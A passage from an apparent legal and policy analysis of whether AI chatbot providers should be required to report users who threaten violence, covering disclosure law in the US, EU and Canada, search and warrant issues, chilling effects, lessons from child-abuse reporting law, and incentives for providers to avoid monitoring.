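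The company may tell another organisation, such as the hospital, if the disclosure is reasonable for investigating a breach of the law and it is reasonable to expect that asking the user first would compromise the investigation. The second condition is easy to meet here, because the blackmailer might well delete or publish the spreadsheet if he knew about the warning. A similar exception for fraud would let a provider warn a bank about a user who is writing scam texts in the bank's name.

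The emergency exception is broader than the American one in one respect, because the company may tell anyone who needs the information, including the intended victim. But it must then promptly give written notice to the person the information is about. A provider that warned a woman about her former husband's threat would have to write to him, even if the letter put her in more danger. The provider could avoid this by calling the police under the exception for crimes, which does not require notice.

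The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), a bill introduced on 15 June, would add "legitimate interest" as a ground for disclosure without consent, according to Mondaq. This would bring Canadian law closer to the GDPR.

| What the provider wants to do | United States, if the 1986 Act covers chatbots | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the hospital that a user has its records | With consent, or perhaps under the 2015 law after a hack | Probably, if it leaves out the user's name | Yes, if asking the user first would compromise an investigation |
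| Give the hospital the user's name | Yes, if the hospital is private | Harder to justify | Yes, if the investigation needs it |
| Tell the police what the user wrote | With consent, after an inadvertent discovery, or in an emergency | In an individual case, or if a law requires it | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe it relates to a crime |

### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. A company that reads messages for its own reasons can therefore report a crime without a warrant. But if the government requires the company to search messages, the company may count as the government's agent. Courts could then exclude the evidence, so a carelessly drafted reporting duty could make criminals harder to convict.

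American courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material because companies don't have to search for it. De Mello Barreto quotes the appeals court in *United States v. Rosenow*: "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A duty that begins when a reviewer finds a serious threat should survive on the same grounds. A duty to report everything the provider should have noticed is much riskier, because it amounts to a duty to search.

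Official pressure can also turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require. The government had removed legal barriers to the tests, strongly encouraged them and claimed a right to the results. If a regulator pressed AI companies to scan for violent users and pass on their names, those scans could also count as government searches, even if the regulator never ordered them.

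The recipient of a report must also be careful about what it opens. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image in an email to known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email and its four attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened everything. The appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent and had conducted a search by examining more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the government needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, though some other courts disagree.

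These cases give AI providers a practical reason to have employees read messages before reporting them. Police who see only what a reviewer has already seen learn nothing beyond the company's own search, but they may need a warrant to open a year of unread conversations. A national office that screened reports would probably face the same limits as NCMEC.

The US Supreme Court strengthened users' privacy in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a credit union robbery, police had obtained Google's location records to find out who had been nearby. The Court treated this as a search but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users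 do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A personal conversation with a chatbot is arguably more private than a phone's location. *Chatrie* doesn't stop a provider from reporting a user voluntarily, but it weakens the argument that users lose all constitutional protection by typing into a company's app. Users of a deployer's product may have a weaker claim. The experts in Perkins Coie's account warned that a court might find a lower expectation of privacy where several companies can see the data.

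The Canadian government's Charter Statement on Bill C-34, tabled in the House of Commons in October, explains that section 8 of the Charter protects people from unreasonable intrusion by the state. In *R. v. Broyles* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether a conversation with a police informer would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. Courts have since used similar reasoning to decide when a private person's search counts as the state's.

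Canadian police may need a warrant even if the company reported without being asked. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a technician found nude photographs of a pupil on a teacher's work laptop, and the school gave the laptop to the police. The Supreme Court held that the school could hand it over, but that the police should have obtained a warrant before searching it. The court still admitted the evidence. A chatbot company that sends the RCMP a full transcript could create a similar problem, so a short summary is safer if there is time to get a warrant.

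The crisis rule in Bill C-34, as introduced in Canada's House of Commons, relies on software to check what users write. A court would probably not treat that check as a police search while the company can choose whether to call the police. If a later regulation required the call, the government would in effect have ordered companies both to check messages and to report what they found.

### What people stop saying

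A lawful duty could still do harm if it made dangerous people keep their plans to themselves. The best-known evidence comes from therapists' duties to warn, which American states adopted at different times and in different forms. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used this variation to compare the change in each state's homicide rate after it adopted a duty with the change in states whose law had stayed the same. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of trends that affected the whole country equally.

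Homicides rose by about 5% where the duty was mandatory. Edwards suggested two explanations: patients might avoid treatment, and therapists might avoid patients who seemed violent. An AI provider could likewise ban risky users early to avoid responsibility for them.

Edwards used state-wide totals, so he could not show that any particular killer had avoided treatment. The duties also spread while crack cocaine and changes in policing were affecting some states more than others, which could distort the comparison. Economists have since found that his method can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect changes over time.

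The size of the effect is also surprising. Fazel and Grann (2006), in *The Population Impact of Severe Mental Illness on Violent Crime*, estimated that patients with severe mental illness committed about one in 20 violent crimes in Sweden. If such patients committed a similar share of American homicides, the number they commit would have to double to raise the total by 5%. Many people in therapy have milder problems, so the result isn't impossible, but it is too uncertain to rule out a duty for AI companies.

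Evidence also suggests that people avoid legal but sensitive subjects when they think the government is watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism over 32 months. Views fell by about 20% soon after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and the earlier upward trend turned downward. Changing public interest in terrorism may explain some of the fall, since the figures don't show who stopped reading or why.

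An experiment with a virtual interviewer comes closer to confiding in a chatbot than reading an encyclopaedia does. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer health questions from an animated character, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. If people confide in chatbots partly because no human seems to be listening, a well-publicised reporting duty that involves human reviewers could make them more guarded.

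Recent research suggests that many chatbot users don't yet know what might happen to their words. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*. Participants mistakenly believed that the health privacy law that binds licensed therapists also protected their chats. They also tended to treat emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial or location data.

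The interviews did not test what participants would write once they knew the truth. A provider could find out by prominently explaining its reporting rules to a random half of its new users, applying the same rules to everyone, and comparing how many in each half later mention violence or suicide.

Until somebody runs such a test, invented numbers can illustrate when silence would outweigh the benefit of a duty. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they plan to kill someone, and the chatbot talks 10% of them out of it. With no reports to the police, that stops 100 attacks. Now suppose a duty to report makes 30% of the planners hide their plans. The chatbot still talks 10% of the other 700 out of it, and the police stop 20% of the remaining 630. That stops 196 attacks in total, more than without the duty. If the police stop only 3% of the 630, the total falls to 89, which is fewer than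 without the duty. With these numbers, the duty does more good than harm if the police stop more than about 5% of the planners who confide in the chatbot but aren't talked out of it.

The calculation leaves out people who are no danger to others. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.8 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a broad duty scared away 5% of them, 90,000 people a week might never see a helpline number. A duty should therefore cover serious threats to others, and providers should tell users clearly that it does not cover suicidal thoughts.

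### Whether chatbots owe less confidentiality than therapists

Lior argues that a duty is easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists because digital confidentiality is weaker, but she acknowledges that an overly broad duty could encourage surveillance of millions of people.

Her argument is only partly right about the law. American health privacy rules let a therapist warn the target of a serious and imminent threat. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets an AI provider tell only the government. The provider would need the user's consent or another exception to warn the target directly, so its duty of confidentiality would be stricter than the therapist's on this point.

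The argument is weaker still as a matter of policy. Confidentiality lets people seek help without fear, and they may rely on it whether or not the law protects it. If users believe their chats are as protected as therapy, they could feel as betrayed by a report as a patient would. Legislators haven't dealt with these conversations, so the lack of legal protection doesn't show that the conversations are less private.

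A better argument for the duty is that people may lose less when they stop confiding in a chatbot than when they stop confiding in a therapist. A patient who stops talking to a therapist may lose treatment from someone who knows the case, and a chatbot is usually a poor substitute for that. But some users have no therapist and may tell only the chatbot. Together, these points support a narrow duty to report a serious danger to somebody's life, which a therapist would normally have to disclose too. They do not justify a lower threshold for chatbots than for therapists.

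### Protecting the person reported

A provider should send each recipient only what that recipient needs. The hospital needs to know which records leaked and when, but not the man's name. The police need his identity and, if there is no time to get a warrant, the messages that alarmed the reviewer. They also need the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI allegedly withheld in the case of the Brazilian farmer. Leaving out the replies protects the user's privacy slightly but could make him look guilty.

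Users should normally learn later that they were reported. Pell and Salgado propose notifying users when the government obtains their data, partly because notice helps expose mistakes. A law could require notice after 90 days and let a judge extend the delay if notice would endanger someone or damage an investigation. Section 36 of Bill C-34 instead forbids a social media company from mentioning a police report when it tells users what it did about flagged content. The section sets no time limit, and legislators should not extend it to chatbots.

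A user who is notified should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. If the provider finds that the decision was wrong, it should do more than restore the account, because the police may still have the report. The GDPR generally requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Reporting laws elsewhere should copy this rule and also require the police to record the correction.

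The law should also limit how long anyone keeps the conversations. Section 41 of Bill C-34 offers a model, although it applies only to social media. After removing violent content, companies must keep it for one year, then destroy it as soon as feasible unless a court order or police demand requires them to keep it. A provider could follow the same timetable for the messages behind a report. It would then keep only a short record of its decision, without the user's name, so that a regulator can check how it applies its rules. The police should delete reports about people they have cleared, because otherwise a single angry message could affect how officers treat someone years later.

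## Whether a duty would make providers look less

A duty that begins once a provider has confirmed misuse is easy to obey, but a provider can avoid it altogether by knowing less. It can switch off its classifiers, delete each conversation as soon as the model has replied, or let flags pile up in a log that no employee reads. If a user is then attacking a hospital and nobody at the company knows, the company has no duty to warn the hospital.

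### What looking costs

Invented figures can show when a provider would save money by not looking for misuse. Suppose a medium-sized provider spends $2 million a year on monitoring. If it stopped, abuse would cost it $2.3 million a year in unpaid bills run up on stolen keys, lost customers and bad publicity. With no duty to tell anyone, monitoring is cheaper.

Now suppose a law requires the provider to report misuse it knows about. If it monitors, it spends another $200,000 a year on reports. It also has a 10% chance each year of mishandling a case it knew about and paying $5 million in fines and damages, which adds an expected $500,000 a year. It avoids both expenses if it doesn't monitor.

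Finally, suppose the law requires the provider to monitor for misuse as well as report it, and a provider that doesn't monitor has a 20% chance each year of a $5 million fine. Its expected fine is then $1 million a year.

| Rule | Yearly cost if it monitors | Yearly cost if it doesn't | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $2.0 million | $2.3 million | Monitor |
| Duty to tell what it knows | $2.7 million | $2.3 million | Don't monitor |
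| Duty to look and tell | $2.7 million | $3.3 million | Monitor |

The duty to tell reduces monitoring here because it adds costs only for a provider that monitors. But a provider that would lose more than $2.7 million from unnoticed abuse monitors under all three rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably lose that much, because they would be in the headlines after a disaster. A small company that hosts other firms' models cheaply is less likely to. The duty to look needs enforcement. If a provider that doesn't monitor has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $2 million to change its choice.

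### Child abuse images: a duty to report but not to search

The closest real test is the American law on child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a company to report such material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Since 2024, a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report has faced a fine of up to $600,000 for a first failure, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. A company that size can be fined up to $1 million if it fails again. The law does not require companies to monitor users or scan for the material.

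Many companies seem to look very little. More than 2,000 have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and five of those made more than 75% of the reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC offers companies a free list of digital fingerprints of known images, and 78 companies were using it at the end of the year. Some of the others may use a different list or have no users who share images, so these numbers don't show how many companies are deliberately not looking.

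Apple is the best-known case of a company accused of looking too little. It made 267 reports in 2023, compared with 1.47 million from Google and 30.6 million from Meta, according to the West Virginia Attorney General (2026), who sued Apple in February. Digital Policy Alert's *West Virginia Attorney General filed lawsuit against Apple* (2026) summarises the state's allegation that Apple deliberately designed its encryption and cloud storage in a way that hinders detection. The totals exaggerate the difference in how hard the companies look, because Google and Meta run huge platforms on which strangers share videos and pictures. Encryption also protects honest customers from thieves and governments. Since federal law does not require Apple to search, the state argues that a manufacturer must sell safe products. If it wins, companies could be liable for not looking even where no statute requires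 them to.

The large AI companies do look for misuse. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and about 70% more in the first half of 2026. xAI made over 135,000 in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026, according to a letter one of its executives sent to the Senate (Fernández, 2026). The rise may be due to more users, more abuse or better detection, but it is not what one would expect if the duty had led these companies to look less.

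A more direct test came in 2024, when Congress extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms' reports about trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. Companies may have relabelled some cases they already reported, and the count doesn't measure how hard they searched. Still, reports rose sharply after Congress extended a duty that applies only once a platform knows of a case.

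Child abuse images are a favourable case, though. Software can find known images cheaply, legitimate customers don't object, and the fines apply only to companies that deliberately fail to report. Looking for violent plans is more expensive, and a company that misjudges one could face a lawsuit over several deaths. Providers therefore have more reason to avoid looking for violent plans than for images.

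### Reports that police cannot use

The same law has also produced many useless reports. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It referred more than 18.8 million to law enforcement as containing enough information to act on, and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that they contained too little information or concerned images already reported many times. The two figures add up to more than the total, which NCMEC does not explain, but they suggest that police could have acted on about 80%. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) puts the share for 2022 at 49%.

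Even a usable report often leads to no arrest or rescue. Grossman and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 7.6% of reports to regional American task forces end in an arrest. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% led to a child being rescued or offered help. Officers also told the researchers that two reports can look almost identical even though only one would lead them to a child who is being abused.

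AI companies supplied some of the least useful reports. Amazon's AI division made about 1.1 million, more than two-thirds of all AI-related reports in 2025, and police could act on none of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The reports concerned material that Amazon had collected from the public web to train its models. Amazon's software compared this material with known abuse images, using what the company called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

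Employees later checked the 1,098,047 items and confirmed 4,376, about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. Matching known images is usually among the most reliable kinds of detection, but it failed here because Amazon accepted loose matches across billions of files and sent the results without anyone checking them first.

Amazon also reported too much while keeping too little information about what it reported. A representative told NCMEC that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. The material came from the public web, so Amazon had no customer to identify, but it could have sent the web addresses, as it later did for confirmed images. xAI did have users to identify, but at first more than 90% of its reports contained too little information about them for police to act. After NCMEC complained, xAI resubmitted reports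 on 28,255 users.

The law permits both of these failures. It leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion", so an almost empty report can satisfy the duty. A company risks a fine if it doesn't report something it knows about, but very little if it reports an innocent picture. The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) quotes Shelby Grossman, the lead researcher, as saying that this encourages platforms to report "potentially borderline content". Her observation fits Takáts's model of banks that report everybody. A duty to report AI misuse should therefore specify what a report must contain, and require a person to check each report before it is sent.

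### Why negligence law also rewards not looking

Negligence law can discourage monitoring even without a reporting statute. Suppose a man describes the same planned attack to two companies' chatbots. The first company's software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it and wrongly dismisses it. The second company has no monitoring. After the attack, the victims' lawyers can show a jury the first company's flag and the reviewer's notes. They have no such record from the second company, and must persuade the court that it had a duty to look.

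The first company may also be liable because it undertook to watch for misuse and did so badly. One of the claims against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge makes this argument. A cautious lawyer might advise a new company not to start watching.

Lior recognises that a broad duty could encourage companies to "avoid monitoring entirely", but thinks courts would probably reject wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm is already happening. She is probably right about the worst cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A company that stopped its staff from reviewing an account flagged for a planned shooting could fit that description.

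A company that never scanned anything would be much harder to catch. It may know that some of its millions of users are dangerous without knowing which ones. It could also give a respectable reason for deleting conversations, since hospitals and law firms ask providers to do that. Lior's reply therefore covers companies that ignore a warning, but not companies that deliberately avoid receiving one.

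Lior also expects companies to respond to a duty by making conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flags them. That would be a good result, because employees would read fewer innocent chats and companies would still learn about the most alarming ones.

### Moving to models that nobody watches

Businesses that don't want their provider reporting on their users could also leave or ask for zero data retention. Even with zero retention, classifiers would still check requests live, and a law could cover what they find, so a provider could not escape the duty by deleting the text afterwards. But the classifiers would still miss attacks spread over many requests.

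The duty would not apply to a model that runs on the user's own phone, computer or server. It could also encourage providers to move features onto users' phones, since that would reduce both their computing costs and the number of reports they have to make.

Users who plan carefully and have technical skills, such as professional hackers, are the most likely to switch to another AI tool. The man near Seoul who threatened Anthropic in a fit of temper was not thinking about the police when he chose his software. The Tumbler Ridge shooter did say she would use another AI tool, but her reason was that ChatGPT had become too cautious, not that she feared a report. Refusals already give dangerous users a reason to leave, so a reporting duty would only add another.

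Reports of child abuse images suggest that many offenders stay on monitored services even when the law requires companies to report such images. In 2025, companies other than Amazon made more than 182,000 reports of people possessing AI-generated abuse images, making them or trying to make them. The figure is evidence that not all offenders have switched to private tools, but it doesn't show how many have.

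A duty to warn could drive some hackers to other services and still increase the number of warnings. Suppose 100 hackers use a service, each against a different target, and the provider notices 20% of them. Without a duty, it warns half of the targets it could warn, which makes 10 warnings. If a duty makes it warn all of them but drives away 10 hackers, it sends 18. The total would fall back to 10 only if 50 hackers left. But if 10 leave and the provider also cuts its monitoring so that it notices only 10% of the rest, it sends 9 warnings, one fewer than without the duty. In this example, halving the share of hackers noticed reduces warnings more than losing 10 hackers does.

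### Making it worthwhile to look

One remedy is a minimum duty to monitor for a short list of harms. The list should be limited to things that software can find easily and a person can check, such as files of stolen keys or a sudden change in the traffic on a deployer's account. The duty should not require providers to scan everyone's messages for violent intent, because that would flag too many innocent people.

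Known child abuse images are an awkward item for such a list in the United States. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) explains that platforms' searches count as private only while they are voluntary, so an order from Congress to search could lead courts to exclude the evidence. This matters less for a warning about a stolen key, because the key's issuer doesn't need evidence that would stand up in court. Somebody could still challenge the compulsory scan itself, so a check of traffic patterns is the safest place to start.

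For threats of violence, a legislature could leave scanning voluntary but give companies that do it properly a safe harbour from liability. Banks are protected from liability for the reports they make. An AI provider also needs protection when its reviewer reads a conversation, reasonably decides not to report it and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the provider will report whenever it is in doubt, or stop reviewing conversations.

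Suppose a safe harbour cut the expected cost of mishandled cases in the example above from $500,000 to $50,000. Under a duty to tell, the provider that monitors would then pay $2.25 million, slightly less than the $2.3 million it would pay if it stopped monitoring. The safe harbour should apply only if a trained person read the most severe flags promptly, followed a written procedure and recorded the reasons. A company with 38 unread flags on one account would not qualify. Because some families could no longer recover damages for an honest mistake, the safe harbour should not protect a company whose executives overrule a reviewer's finding of a serious threat.

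A safe harbour gives a company no reason to start monitoring if it would save a lot by not monitoring. The End OSEAC Coalition's *STOP CSAM Letter* supports a bill in Congress that would let victims of child exploitation sue companies that "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" facilitate it, and would require annual transparency reports. Liability for recklessness could reach a company that ignores an obvious danger, even if it doesn't know about a particular user. But "recklessly" is vague, and for violent speech this liability could bring back the fear that leads companies to report everyone.

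Audits address the problem more directly, and some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny works. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley asked eight companies to explain their poor reports. By August, NCMEC said that all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had begun to have people confirm images from the web before reporting them, and xAI was including names, email addresses and the prompts behind generated images. However, the senator was reporting on his own inquiry, and the committee published no new figures for how many reports police could use. The inquiry also improved reports that companies were already making, and that is easier than getting a company to look for misuse it would rather not find.

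An auditor could test how hard a provider looks for misuse by opening ordinary accounts and sending it dummy stolen keys and scripted attack plans. The auditor would count how many the software flagged, how many a person read, and how long that took. Unlike a count of reports, this test would expose a company that had quietly raised its classifier's threshold to reduce its reviewers' work. The provider and auditor would need to agree in advance on how to keep a test from reaching the police.
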